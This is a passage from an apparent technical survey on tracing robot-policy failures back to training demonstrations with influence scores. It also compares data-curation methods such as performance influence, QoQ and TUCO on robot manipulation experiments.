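Dass and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-ranked recordings from Open X-Embodiment typically resembled each other and often came from the same robot or dataset. They explain this by noting that similar states can come with very different actions, which may help or harm the policy on the target task. Recordings that look nothing like the task have little effect either way and end up in the middle of the ranking.

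The same pattern appears in image classification. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the most positive scores for a test image usually resemble it and share its class, while those with the most negative scores resemble it but belong to a different class. For robots, the action corresponds to the class, which fits the decomposition by Jeong and colleagues.

Noise could produce the same pattern. Recordings close to the target task have the largest effects on the held-out loss, so the errors in their estimated effects could also be largest, pushing some to the top of the ranking and others to the bottom. Training a policy on the lowest-ranked recordings would help separate the two explanations, because if those recordings are harmful, the policy should do worse than one trained on a random selection from the same datasets. Dass and colleagues report no such test and leave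 the effect of these fine differences on the policy to future work.

The finding implies that an engineer can't always tell which demonstrations are harmful by watching the recordings. A helpful demonstration and a harmful one may differ by a few millimetres in the commanded motion, which is easier to find by comparing the recorded actions than by watching the video.

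## Tracing an observed failure to suspect demonstrations

To trace a failure, an engineer starts from the recording of a failed rollout and works back to the training data. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Find the moment in the run that decided the failure.
2. Choose the query, which is the action or outcome that the scores should explain.
3. Score every demonstration against the query.
4. Look for what the top-ranked suspects have in common.
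5. Retrain the policy without them.
6. Run the new policy in the situations where the old one failed.

The first four steps produce a hypothesis, and the last two test it. Robot attribution experiments mostly cover scoring, retraining and testing. Most of the evidence on finding the deciding moment comes from failure-diagnosis research that does not involve training data.

### Finding the moment that decided the failure

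The mistake that causes a robot to fail can happen well before any visible problem. *ReTrace* (2026), which describes a robot system that corrects itself over repeated attempts, gives the example of a robot that grasps, lifts and rotates a plug without trouble but holds it in a way that makes a collision likely during insertion. An engineer who looked only at the collision would search the training data for bad insertions, although the fault lies in the grasp.

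Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, measured how much such a mistake can hurt performance. They used coding agents, which are language models that write and revise programs, to control simulated robots. On a wrench-hanging task, some agents were told only how each attempt ended. These agents kept rewriting the final reaching motion, although the robot had missed because of an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Their programs succeeded in 7% of new scenes, compared with 90% for agents that also received the result of each intermediate step.

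On a syringe-packing task the result was reversed: agents that saw only the ending scored 90%, and those that saw every step scored 50%. Chen and colleagues explain that a syringe lying across the container's opening already shows what went wrong. Each program ran on only ten new scenes, so the single-task figures are rough. The robots also ran written programs with named steps, which a policy trained by behaviour cloning lacks, so the engineer has to divide its run into phases.

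The simplest way to do this is to watch the recording. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers compare the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state and mark errors such as a failed grasp as candidate causes. If the robot later grasps the object but then fails to place it, they attribute the failure to the placement. In a check on 30 failed runs, the majority label of three independent reviewers matched the original label in 27. This shows that the labels are consistent, but the reviewers could still all make the same mistake. For example, reviewers who check only whether each subtask reached its own goal would all pass the plug grasp.

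Automatic rules have a similar weakness. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, define the onset of a failure as the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the first phase that the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier. They use the onset to train an alarm, and it works for that purpose, but for the plug it would fall around the insertion, long after the grasp.

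Repeating part of the run gives more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues trained a failure classifier on labels obtained by repeating a task with the same grasp, then audited it on 250 real-robot runs. Of the 58 failures, 51 could clearly be attributed to either the grasp or the later motion, and the classifier was right about 49 of these. An engineer with a simulator could also restore the saved state at several moments and run the policy 20 times from each. If the cup robot succeeds in 80% of runs restarted before the lift and 15% of those restarted after it, the lift caused the failure. On a real robot, someone has to reset the arm and cup by hand, which is less exact.

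*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) describes another way to repeat runs. It starts each run from the same state, replaces one type of policy input during chosen phases, lets the run continue to its end, and measures the effect on final success. This shows in which phase an input mattered, which narrows the search but does not identify the faulty action.

### Choosing the query

Suppose that the cup robot lifts the cup too little at second 4 and hits the shelf edge at second 7. Different queries about this run should put different demonstrations at the top:

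| Query | Demonstrations that should rank highest | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The action at contact | those that push a cup forward near a shelf | no operator recorded this state, so the estimate extrapolates |
| The actions during the lift | those with a low lift | depends on having found the right moment |
| Every action in the failed run | those that support any part of the run | includes the faultless approach and grasp |
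| Every action in many runs, weighted by outcome | those that support failures more than successes | mixes different causes of failure |

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) scored recordings of a robot putting a Coke can into a bin. The successful and failed demonstrations contained the same faultless reaching motion, so the researchers cut it from the recordings used as the query.

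When a policy outputs many actions at once, the state to query is the one in which it generated the faulty sequence, which may be seconds before the robot carried out the faulty part. For example, the version of π0 that Agia and colleagues fine-tuned predicts 50 steps at 10 steps per second, so a single camera image can determine up to five seconds of motion.

Two different errors can also produce the same action. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, video doesn't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues look for activation patterns in the policy that accompany events such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If the closing pattern is active but the nearness pattern is not, they diagnose an early decision to close. Action influence does not separate the two errors, but the diagnosis helps an engineer decide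 whether to check the top-ranked demonstrations for gripper timing or for the bowl's appearance.

If the engineer knows what the robot should have done, the query can include that. Write $a'$ for the action taken in state $s'$ and $a^*$ for the correct one. The quantity to explain becomes

$$f(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')-\log\pi_\theta(a^*|s'),$$

and the score of a training pair is the difference between its influences on the two actions. In the one-weight policy from the section on influence functions, suppose that the robot takes its most probable action in state 2, which is 1.2, when it should have taken 2.0. Action influence gives every training pair a score of zero here. With the contrast, (2,0) scores +1.54, (2,2) scores −1.02 and each copy of (1,1) scores −0.26, so the contradictory pair is the main support for the error. The contrast should also cancel the influence of demonstrations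 that support lifting in general. Neither Agia and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested such a query on a robot.

### Reading the top of the list

Engineers can score demonstrations with the methods already described. They can use action influence for a chosen moment, performance influence for a set of runs, or the formulas of Li and colleagues if they know the robot's dynamics. Working out what the top-ranked demonstrations have in common is harder than scoring them.

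Any feature the suspects share has to be compared with its frequency in the whole dataset. Operator C recorded 40 of the 200 cup demonstrations, so a random 20 would include about four of C's. If 14 of the top 20 suspects are C's, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if C always recorded in the late afternoon, those 14 also share their lighting, and the scores don't show whether the lift or the light is responsible. An engineer who checks dozens of features will also find a few that stand out by chance.

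This step was easy in Agia and colleagues' experiments because they had built the relevant groups into the data and could count how many demonstrations from each group the method kept. They list interpreting influential demonstrations as future work.

### Retraining and testing again

Retraining without the suspect demonstrations is the only way to test whether they mattered, and even then the result can be unclear. In the cup example, deleting C's demonstrations raised successes from 80 to 88 out of 100. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to +18 percentage points, so luck could explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 88%, the engineers would need about 330 rollouts of each policy. They would also need several training runs and a comparison with policies trained after deleting 40 random demonstrations.

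The engineers must test the new policy on more than the situation that caused the failure. If they deleted C's demonstrations, testing only the middle shelf would not reveal that the cup robot can no longer use the bottom shelf.

A successful retraining also confirms only the effect of deleting the whole group. If 10 of the 40 deleted recordings caused the failure, the engineers have discarded 30 good ones. Finding this out takes further training runs with only part of the group deleted.

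### A strategy that stopped working

Agia and colleagues ran two real-robot experiments in which the data contained a known cause of failure. In one, TuckBox, a Franka arm has to move a recycling bin under a receptacle. Of the 120 demonstrations, all successful, 80 slide the bin into place and 40 first pick it up and put it down in front of the receptacle. Before testing, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which makes sliding unreliable but can't be seen from outside.

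The policy trained on the uncurated data slid the bin and failed in every trial. Agia and colleagues computed performance influence from 25 of these failed rollouts and used the scores to choose training data for new policies. These policies picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

When every return is −1, the scores rank demonstrations by how strongly they support what the robot did. This was enough because the robot always behaved the same way and the dataset also contained demonstrations of an alternative. Without the 40 pick-and-place demonstrations, the scores would have ranked the sliding demonstrations against one another, and deleting demonstrations could not have taught the robot to lift the bin.

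The robot slid the bin in all 25 rollouts. Agia and colleagues used this knowledge to choose the data for a comparison policy, keeping pick-and-place demonstrations before any sliding ones, and its success rate was similar. The scores therefore led to the same diagnosis a person could have made by watching the rollouts, but without any labels for the two strategies.

Methods that score the quality of a recording did badly here. DemInf, which keeps demonstrations whose actions are varied overall but predictable from the state, rated the more variable pick-and-place demonstrations as low quality. The variant of performance influence that adds a quality score did the same. Policies trained on their selections went back to sliding.

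### A misleading background

The other experiment, Bookshelf, involves pulling a target book off a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically so that the upper book does not fall. The 120 demonstrations are split as follows:

| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
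| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two motions are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. The researchers tested the policy only with a white background, varying the number and position of other books. The policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers filtered out half of the training demonstrations by performance influence, the success rate was 84%.

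Every policy in both experiments had 25 trials. The Wilson formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives these uncertainties:

| Experiment | Training data | Successes in 25 trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckBox | uncurated | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |
| TuckBox | curated | 21 or 22 | 84–88% | 65–96% |
| Bookshelf | uncurated | 11 | 44% | 27–63% |
| Bookshelf | curated | 21 | 84% | 65–94% |

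The improvement in TuckBox is far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. In Bookshelf the gain is 40 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 60, so the method almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and Agia and colleagues report averages over several seeds only for their simulated tasks.

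### Why a classifier pointed to the wrong cause

Bookshelf also shows how a reasonable method can reach the wrong conclusion. Demo-SCORE, an earlier curation method, trains a classifier to tell the states of successful rollouts from those of failed ones. It then keeps the demonstrations whose states look like success. (In TuckBox it could not be used at all, because there were no successful rollouts to learn from.)

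In Bookshelf, the robot tends to succeed when the target book stands alone and to fail when another book lies on top. A classifier trained to distinguish successes from failures will therefore learn to treat the stacked book as a sign of failure. The white background triggers the horizontal pull, but the classifier cannot use it as a signal because the background is present in every rollout.

Selecting demonstrations with this classifier would remove those that contain a stacked book, which are the only ones that teach the vertical pull. In the extreme case, only the 60 horizontal pulls would remain, and the robot would knock down the upper book every time. Agia and colleagues say this appears to be why Demo-SCORE did poorly.

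Performance influence starts from the robot's actions. In the failed rollouts, the robot pulled horizontally in front of a white background. The demonstrations that make this action more probable are the 60 horizontal pulls with a white background. Removing some of them makes the mix of motions on a white background more balanced.

But none of those 60 demonstrations contains a mistake, since a horizontal pull is correct for a single book. The problem is that the four combinations of book arrangement and background colour are unevenly represented, and one is missing. Recording single books against a dark background and more stacks against a white one should also weaken the link between colour and motion. The scores identify recordings that could be deleted, even when recording new ones would be a better fix.

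### Using failed rollouts as the query

Lee and colleagues' method, QoQ, normally compares the training gradients of each demonstration with those of a few good demonstrations and favours the closest matches. To test a different way of learning from failures, they replaced the good demonstrations with the policy's own rollouts in one experiment.

The task was to grasp a cabinet's door handle and pull the door open, with the cabinet in five different positions. A policy trained on 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 20 rollouts. Lee and colleagues scored each demonstration against the 5 successes and subtracted its score against the 15 failures, weighting each part by its number of rollouts, so the failures counted three times as much as the successes. They then retrained the policy on the 100 demonstrations with the highest totals.

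The new policy had a higher success rate than the one trained on all the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues compare the two in a bar chart but do not discuss how many of the 50 failed demonstrations the method removed. That number would show whether the gain came from finding the failed demonstrations. A random choice of 100 demonstrations would have kept about 33 of them.

The subtraction also penalizes demonstrations that teach the parts of a failed rollout that went well. If a failed attempt to open a cabinet includes a good approach to the handle, a demonstration that teaches this approach loses points. The successful rollouts only partly compensate for this, because they have a third of the weight.

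### Tests with planted faults

The most convincing way to check a diagnostic method is to put known faults into the data and see whether the method finds them. Koh and Liang did this early on with mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training set. They ranked emails by each one's influence on its own loss, and checking them in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a similar test on a classifier with 10% of its labels changed at random. Ranking examples by influence on their own loss doesn't involve any particular failure, so it can find suspicious examples but can't connect them to a given error.

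In robotics, Lee and colleagues came close to such a test by mixing successful and failed demonstrations. They scored the mixture against 10 successful demonstrations and kept as many recordings as there were successful ones:

| Task | Successful / failed demonstrations | Share of good data before selection | After selection with QoQ | After the best resemblance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin, simulated | 100 / 100 | 55.4% | 99.4% | 67.8% |
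| Grasping a banana, real robot | 60 / 40 | 58.7% | 83.6% | 67.3% |

The shares are measured in state-action pairs. On the real robot, about 10 of the 60 recordings that QoQ kept were failures, so it must have discarded a similar number of good ones. QoQ also had the highest accuracy on 200 recordings from DROID, a dataset collected in many different places. But the faulty demonstrations in these tests had visibly failed, and the query consisted of good demonstrations. The tests therefore show that gradients can separate good recordings from bad ones, but not that they can trace a failed rollout to its cause.

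Li and colleagues ran tests with corrupted demonstrations and computed scores starting from a run that breaks a safety limit. Starting from such a run is closer to what an investigator needs, but their results on small simulated controllers were uneven.

The TuckBox and Bookshelf experiments start from real failures, but the researchers had designed the cause into the data. The responsible demonstrations made up two thirds of the dataset in TuckBox and half in Bookshelf. Neither experiment tested the much harder problem of finding five harmful demonstrations among 200 that all complete the task.

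### Failures without a guilty demonstration

Some failures happen because of gaps in the demonstrations. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots to recover from errors, points out that human demonstrations reflect the operators' habits and omit many situations. A policy trained only on successes can learn to judge its progress from its arm's position instead of the state of the scene. If the cup robot misses the cup and lifts, its arm is where it would be after a successful grasp, so it may continue to the shelf with an empty gripper. The policy has no example of what to do after a missed grasp because no operator recorded one followed by a second attempt.

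Attribution still ranks the demonstrations for this failure. At an exact minimum of the training loss, performance influences sum to zero, so some demonstrations must get negative scores unless every score is zero. For the missed grasp, the most negative scores would probably go to ordinary demonstrations of lifting and carrying, and deleting them would only leave the policy with less training data for those skills.

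Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, in which data were also missing, shows that the ranking can still be useful. The four remaining children stood out in the scores and pointed to the part of the data that had become too thin, although their records were not faulty.

To check for a gap in the data, an engineer can search for demonstrations that resemble the state at the deciding moment. Resemblance is useful here because the question is whether the data covers the situation at all. If nothing comes close, recording ten new demonstrations and retraining is a better test than deleting old ones. If retraining without the top suspects does no better than retraining without randomly chosen demonstrations, that also suggests a gap, although poor attribution scores would give the same result.

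Filtering can create gaps in the training data. In another of Agia and colleagues' datasets, where the task is to tie a rope in a figure of eight, the demonstrations labelled as lower quality include retries and recoveries. Removing low-quality demonstrations improved the policy on that task, but on a robot that often misses its first grasp, the same filter could remove the only examples of a second attempt.

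The scores also can't reveal faults outside the training data. If a gripper pad wears out or someone knocks a camera out of position, the policy may fail with the same weights that worked the week before, and the scores will still point to the demonstrations behind whatever the robot did. In TuckBox, too, the policy had not changed, and the failures began when the load in the bin shifted. Deleting the sliding demonstrations made sense because the bin's load can move, but if the cause had been a loose part inside the bin, fixing the bin would have been simpler. Before scoring any data, engineers should check that the robot moved as commanded and that its sensors worked, and run the same policy on a second robot if they have one.

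Attribution can also miss the source of a fault in a fine-tuned VLA. If the engineers score only the 200 cup demonstrations, one of them will rank highest even if the policy learned the fault during pretraining.

### One run or the average

Agia's dissertation presents performance influence as a way to trace successes and failures in deployment back to demonstrations. The score is an average over rollouts, and the experiments evaluate it by the average success rate after retraining, so neither explains why a particular rollout failed.

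The average can hide a less common cause of failure. Suppose that 16 of the cup robot's 20 failures come from low lifts and 4 from a loose grip. The low lifts will largely determine the ranking, and the demonstrations that taught the loose grip may even score well if they also helped many successful runs. Sorting the failures by type before scoring reduces this problem, but leaves only four runs for estimating the loose-grip scores.

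For a single accident, both the query and the test should be based on that run alone. The engineers can return the robot to the recorded starting position and run the old policy many times, then do the same with the policy trained without the suspect demonstrations. If the old policy drops the cup in 12 of 40 attempts and the new one in 2 of 40, the suspect demonstrations made this accident more likely.

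## Removing and selecting demonstrations by score

Engineers can use a ranking of demonstrations by their effect on the success rate to build a better training set, even when they have no particular failure to investigate. Most experiments on attribution for robots test this use, because retraining the policy shows directly whether the new training set is better.

### Filtering, selection and redundancy

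Agia and colleagues define two tasks. In filtering, engineers remove $k$ demonstrations from the dataset $D$. In selection, they add $k$ demonstrations from a new batch $B$. Either way, they want the group $S$ that gives the retrained policy the highest average return:

$$S_{\text{filter}}=\arg\max_{S\subseteq D,\ |S|=k}J(D\setminus S),\qquad S_{\text{select}}=\arg\max_{S\subseteq B,\ |S|=k}J(D\cup S).$$

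There are about $4.5\times10^{47}$ ways to remove 50 of the 200 cup demonstrations, so nobody can train a policy for each one. Ranking by score avoids this search. If a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores, the best $k$ demonstrations to remove are those with the lowest scores, and the best $k$ to add are those with the highest.

This greedy choice ignores redundancy, because each score describes one demonstration's effect on the current policy, regardless of which others are chosen. Suppose the cup robot often fails on the middle shelf and occasionally on the top one, and a new batch contains 30 similar recordings for the middle shelf and 10 for the top. The middle-shelf recordings would probably all score higher, since they address the more common failure, so the best 20 would all be for that shelf. The first five might fix the problem and the other 15 add almost nothing, while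 the top shelf gets no new data. The engineers could add five, retrain and score the batch again, but each round takes another training run and another set of rollouts.

The ranking also doesn't show how many demonstrations to filter out. All 40 of operator C's demonstrations may score badly, although removing 20 might be enough to stop the low lifts on the middle shelf. Agia and colleagues leave the choice of $k$ as an open question.

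### Human labels and policy performance

The RoboMimic benchmark includes quality labels, so the scores can be compared with human judgement. The Lift, Square and Transport tasks each have 300 demonstrations, labelled in three quality tiers (six for Transport). Agia and colleagues started filtering from a random two thirds of the demonstrations and selection from a random third. They computed performance influence from 100 rollouts, then trained new policies on the curated data with three random seeds and tested each in 500 rollouts.

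DemInf, which scores recordings without running the policy, kept the data with the best human labels, but policies trained on data chosen by performance influence did as well or better. The labels were also a poor guide to policy performance. Removing the worst-labelled demonstrations first raised the average quality of the data with every step, yet the success rate fell on two of the three tasks.

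The tasks also differed in how much data they needed:

- **Lift:** the policy succeeded every time when trained on all the data, and about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance.
- **Square:** removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.
- **Transport:** filtering helped, and the best policies beat the official diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations and a tenth of its weights.

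Based on a handful of tasks, Agia and colleagues hypothesize that curation helps most on complex tasks that require precision, where clumsy demonstrations do more damage.

Figure-8, a rope-tying task on a real robot, has a dataset of 160 demonstrations in four equal quality tiers. The best demonstrations progress steadily. Curating by performance influence improved the original policy's success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection. The quality tiers were a good guide for curation here because the low-quality demonstrations harmed the policy.

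### When a quality score helps

The variant of performance influence that adds a quality score gave the highest success rates on RoboMimic and beat selection by human label in three of five comparisons. It also improved the results on Figure-8.

On TuckBox, adding the quality score made the policy go back to sliding. On Bookshelf, adding it also did worse than using performance influence alone, because the horizontal pull varies less than the vertical one and so received a higher quality score. In both cases the quality score favoured the behaviour that was causing the failures. The score does not depend on the returns, so observing more failures does not correct it.

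The variant suits datasets in which the bad demonstrations are erratic. When the fault is a smooth, consistent habit, the variant is likely to favor the demonstrations that show it. An engineer investigating a failure usually doesn't yet know which case applies, so performance influence alone is the safer starting point.

### Transfer to a larger policy

Agia and colleagues next asked whether data chosen for a small policy would also help a large one. They fine-tuned π0 on the Figure-8 and TuckBox datasets that they had curated with diffusion policies. Each fine-tuning run took about 15 hours on two RTX 4090 graphics processors.

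Without curation, π0 could not complete either task reliably. The curated datasets raised its success rate significantly, so pretraining on many other tasks had not taught it to ignore poor demonstrations. On the uncurated data, π0 did better than the diffusion policy, but on the curated data it did about as well or slightly worse. Adding the quality score harmed the TuckBox results again.

Agia and colleagues attribute the transfer to both policies being able to fit the training data closely and so learn similar behaviour. A brittle sliding motion, for example, is a fault in the recordings whichever policy learns from them. Transfer would let engineers use a small policy to curate data for a large one, but they warn that the same demonstration can affect different policies differently. Jeong and colleagues found such differences between Octo-Small and SmolVLA when they added data from other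 tasks. Transfer is therefore more plausible for filtering obvious faults out of one task's data than for choosing helpful recordings from a varied archive. Choosing from a varied archive may require scoring the data with the large policy itself, as *ATHENA* does.

### Comparing gradients with good demonstrations

Lee and colleagues' method, QoQ, does not need rollouts. Instead, the engineer supplies a small validation set $V$ of good demonstrations. For each state-action pair, the method computes the gradient of the action's log-probability and scales it to length 1:

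$$g(s,a)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\|}.$$

For flow-matching policies, the gradient of the training loss replaces that of the log-probability. The score of a training pair is its largest dot product with any pair in the validation set,

$$q(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\ g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a),$$

and the score of a demonstration is the average over its pairs. The engineer keeps the $N$ demonstrations with the highest averages.

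Lee and colleagues drop the influence function's Hessian to save compute, as TracIn does. They also scale the gradients, which the influence function does not do. Scaling stops a few outliers from dominating but discards the size of the policy's errors. If the gradients come from a linear last layer, the dot product becomes the similarity of the two states multiplied by how closely the two errors agree in direction. A moment that the policy already reproduces almost perfectly can then score as high as one that it gets badly wrong, although training on the first would change the policy little.

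The maximum replaces the usual average because a demonstration contains different behaviours. If a training moment in which the robot lifts a cup has dot products of 0, 0.9 and −0.3 with validation moments of reaching, lifting and placing, its average is 0.2 and its maximum is 0.9. A vaguely related moment with 0.3 for all three would have a higher average but a lower maximum. But the maximum also ignores the −0.3, so a lift that helps on one shelf and hurts on another could still get a high score.

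Averaging scores over whole demonstrations preserves coverage. When Lee and colleagues selected individual state-action pairs instead, they got many grasping moments but lost the reaching motions and some of the alternative ways to succeed.

QoQ separated successful from failed demonstrations well, as the previous section described, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected also did better. On the simulated can task, a small Transformer policy succeeded 99.2% of the time with QoQ, compared with 76.0% with the best resemblance method. On the real banana-grasping task, GR00T N1, an open VLA, succeeded 86.7% of the time with QoQ, compared with 56.7%.

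Another experiment used no failed demonstrations. The robot had to move a banana, but the training data consisted of 20 demonstrations each of moving a peach, a mango, a snack and gum. Lee and colleagues used 10 banana demonstrations as the validation set and kept the 40 training demonstrations with the highest scores. The resulting policy succeeded 93.3% of the time. A policy trained with Behavior Retrieval, which selects demonstrations by resemblance, succeeded 20% of the time, less often than one trained on all 80 demonstrations.

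On the banana-grasping task, replacing the maximum with an average reduced both the success rate and the share of good data, and choosing individual pairs reduced the success rate. The choice of network layers hardly affected the share of good data, which was 82.7% with gradients from the vision-language backbone, 83.6% with gradients from the action-generating part and 82.1% with both. Using only one part of the network therefore saves compute with little loss.

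Lee and colleagues had an advantage in these results because they usually kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successful ones, and an engineer may not know that number. When it is unknown, they suggest keeping half of the data and recommend trying several sizes. They also argue that averaging over all validation data, as CUPID and DataMIL do, is unstable. Their ablation supports this for their own gradients, but they did not run CUPID or DataMIL.

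### Choosing demonstrations that complement each other

Zhu and colleagues address redundancy directly with TUCO, published in October 2026. It selects simulated demonstrations for co-training, in which a policy learns from a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones. Recall that TUCO lists a demonstration's influence on each scored rollout and splits the list $\mathbf{x}_i$ into a part along the returns and a remainder:

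$$\mathbf{x}_i=u_i\hat{\mathbf{y}}+\mathbf{z}_i,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the list of returns scaled to length 1. The number $u_i$ carries the same ranking as performance influence, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ shows which rollouts the demonstration affects more than its score alone would imply.

The method first discards candidates with a negative score or a list almost unrelated to the returns. It then measures how varied a chosen set $S$ is by

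$$G(S)=\log\det\Big(I+\rho\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the remainder scaled to length 1, $w_i$ is the demonstration's score divided by the average score, and $\rho=0.1$. The determinant grows with the volume that the remainders span. Starting from an empty set, the method repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest sum of its standardised score and $\lambda=0.2$ times its standardised gain in $G$.

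Suppose the set already contains 50 demonstrations with average scores and remainders in the same direction. Adding another like them would increase $G$ by $\log(1+0.1/6)$, or about 0.017. If the added demonstration's remainder were instead at right angles to theirs, the increase would be $\log 1.1$, or about 0.095, nearly six times as much.

The formula counts opposite remainders as the same direction, which is hard to justify when all the rollouts succeed. A demonstration that supports only the first rollout and one that supports every rollout except the first have exactly opposite remainders, so TUCO treats them as redundant although they complement each other.

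On the RoboMimic tasks, TUCO had the highest or joint highest success rate in 18 of 25 comparisons. With half of the Square data removed, TUCO beat ranking by performance influence by 14.2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report that training on the remaining half gave a better policy than training on the full dataset, whereas Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration hurt. The findings probably differ because ranking by score alone removes demonstrations that the policy needs in combination.

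The real-robot experiment used 10 successful real rollouts per task, both as demonstrations and to compute the scores. Each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, and the researchers ran the resulting policy 40 times on each task:

| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real demonstrations | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| with all simulated data | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
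| with a random half | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| with Success Similarity | 5.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| with FAKTUAL (variety only) | 10.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 61.7% |
| with DataMIL (simplified) | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| with performance influence | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| with TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

Training on a random half of the simulated data did no better on average than training on all of it, so the gains come from which demonstrations the methods chose. TUCO had 15 more successes than performance influence in 120 trials, and the 95% interval for the difference in success rate is about 2 to 23 percentage points. That interval does not account for variation between training runs, and Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the real robot. They also simplified the competing methods. For example, their version of DataMIL compares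 gradients in a single step instead of differentiating through training.

In the tests between two simulators, with three seeds per policy, the average gain over performance influence was only the 2.1 points mentioned earlier, and it depended on $\lambda$. The success rates that Zhu and colleagues list imply an average gain of 0.1 points at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.7 points at $\lambda=0.5$. Ranking by score therefore seems to supply most of the benefit, and the correction for redundancy adds a smaller and less certain amount.

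### Methods that use no attribution

DemInf, from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), measures how much the state reveals about the action:

$$I(S;A)=\mathcal H(A)-\mathcal H(A|S).$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions in the data, and $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. DemInf requires no rollouts, so it is the natural choice before anyone has trained a policy. However, it assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and its selection is greedy, since removing one demonstration changes the true scores of the rest.

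Agia and colleagues found that Demo-SCORE, the rollout classifier that did poorly on Bookshelf, was also relatively ineffective on RoboMimic, where successful and failed rollouts pass through similar states. On Figure-8 it discarded some good demonstrations and kept worse ones. It should do better when failed rollouts look different from successful ones early on, for example after a missed grasp. Agia and colleagues used their own implementation and, on the real robot, gave it rollouts from only one checkpoint, so their tests may understate its performance.

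Retrieval methods search for recordings that resemble good demonstrations. Behavior Retrieval compresses state-action pairs with a neural network and compares the results, while Flow Retrieval does the same with the motion between video frames. Success Similarity, a simple method from Agia and colleagues, compares the states in a demonstration with those in successful rollouts. It doesn't require training a classifier and performed about as well as Demo-SCORE, but it did worse than performance influence on every task. Retrieval works best when the archive resembles the target task, as on LIBERO, where it nearly matched DataMIL.

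| Method | What the engineer must supply | Main computation | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemInf | successful demonstrations | estimating mutual information | Figure-8, before any rollouts |
| Demo-SCORE | successful and failed rollouts | small classifiers | no clear win in these tests |
| Retrieval | a few good demonstrations | usually training an encoder | archives close to the task |
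| Performance influence | 25 to 100 rollouts | about as much as training the policy | Transport, TuckBox, Bookshelf |
| QoQ | 10 to 20 good demonstrations | gradients from part of the network | mixed successes and failures |
| TUCO | rollouts, or successful real runs | influence scores and a search over subsets | simulated data for a real robot |

Many evaluations of curation methods measure how well they detect bad demonstrations, which can be a misleading guide to policy performance. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven simple metrics on a simulated task with 16 good demonstrations and 64 in which the robot dropped a bowl. Each metric selected 60 demonstrations for training. The policy trained on the best detector's selection succeeded 13.3% of the time, while one trained on a weaker detector's selection succeeded 90.0% of the time. Bedi reports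 a rank correlation of −0.14 between detection and success, but the paper's results table gives +0.07. With only seven metrics, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Even perfect detection would have left 44 bad demonstrations among the 60, so the experiment mostly shows how sensitive a policy can be to which bad demonstrations remain.

Differences in demonstration length can also make a detector look better than it is. The failed demonstrations in Bedi's data ran for 500 steps and the good ones for about 325, so several metrics separated them perfectly until he cut them all to the same length. Performance influence may have a similar weakness when it sums over steps and the demonstrations differ in length. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that metrics based only on actions miss structural errors in a task, such as dropping an object, and that curating with them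 does not help.

Improvement over the uncurated dataset is also weak evidence unless a random subset of the same size does worse. A small gain over a random subset can still be luck. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), policies trained on a random half of a simulated can dataset and on an uncurated control set of the same size differed by 2 percentage points over ten seeds per condition, with a confidence interval from about −7 to +3 points.

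## Attribution for billion-parameter robot models

Attribution scores computed on a small policy measure how demonstrations affect that policy, even if the data they select also helps a larger one. Engineers need gradients from a vision-language-action model (VLA) itself to find out which demonstrations made it fail. *ATHENA*, published in June 2026, computes these gradients for π0, which has 3.3 billion weights, and uses the resulting estimates of influence on performance to choose fine-tuning data.

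### Where the basic method breaks down

The main test uses RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Its 2,500 demonstrations cover 50 tasks and total 9.34 hours, or 560,500 state-action pairs at 16.67 steps per second.

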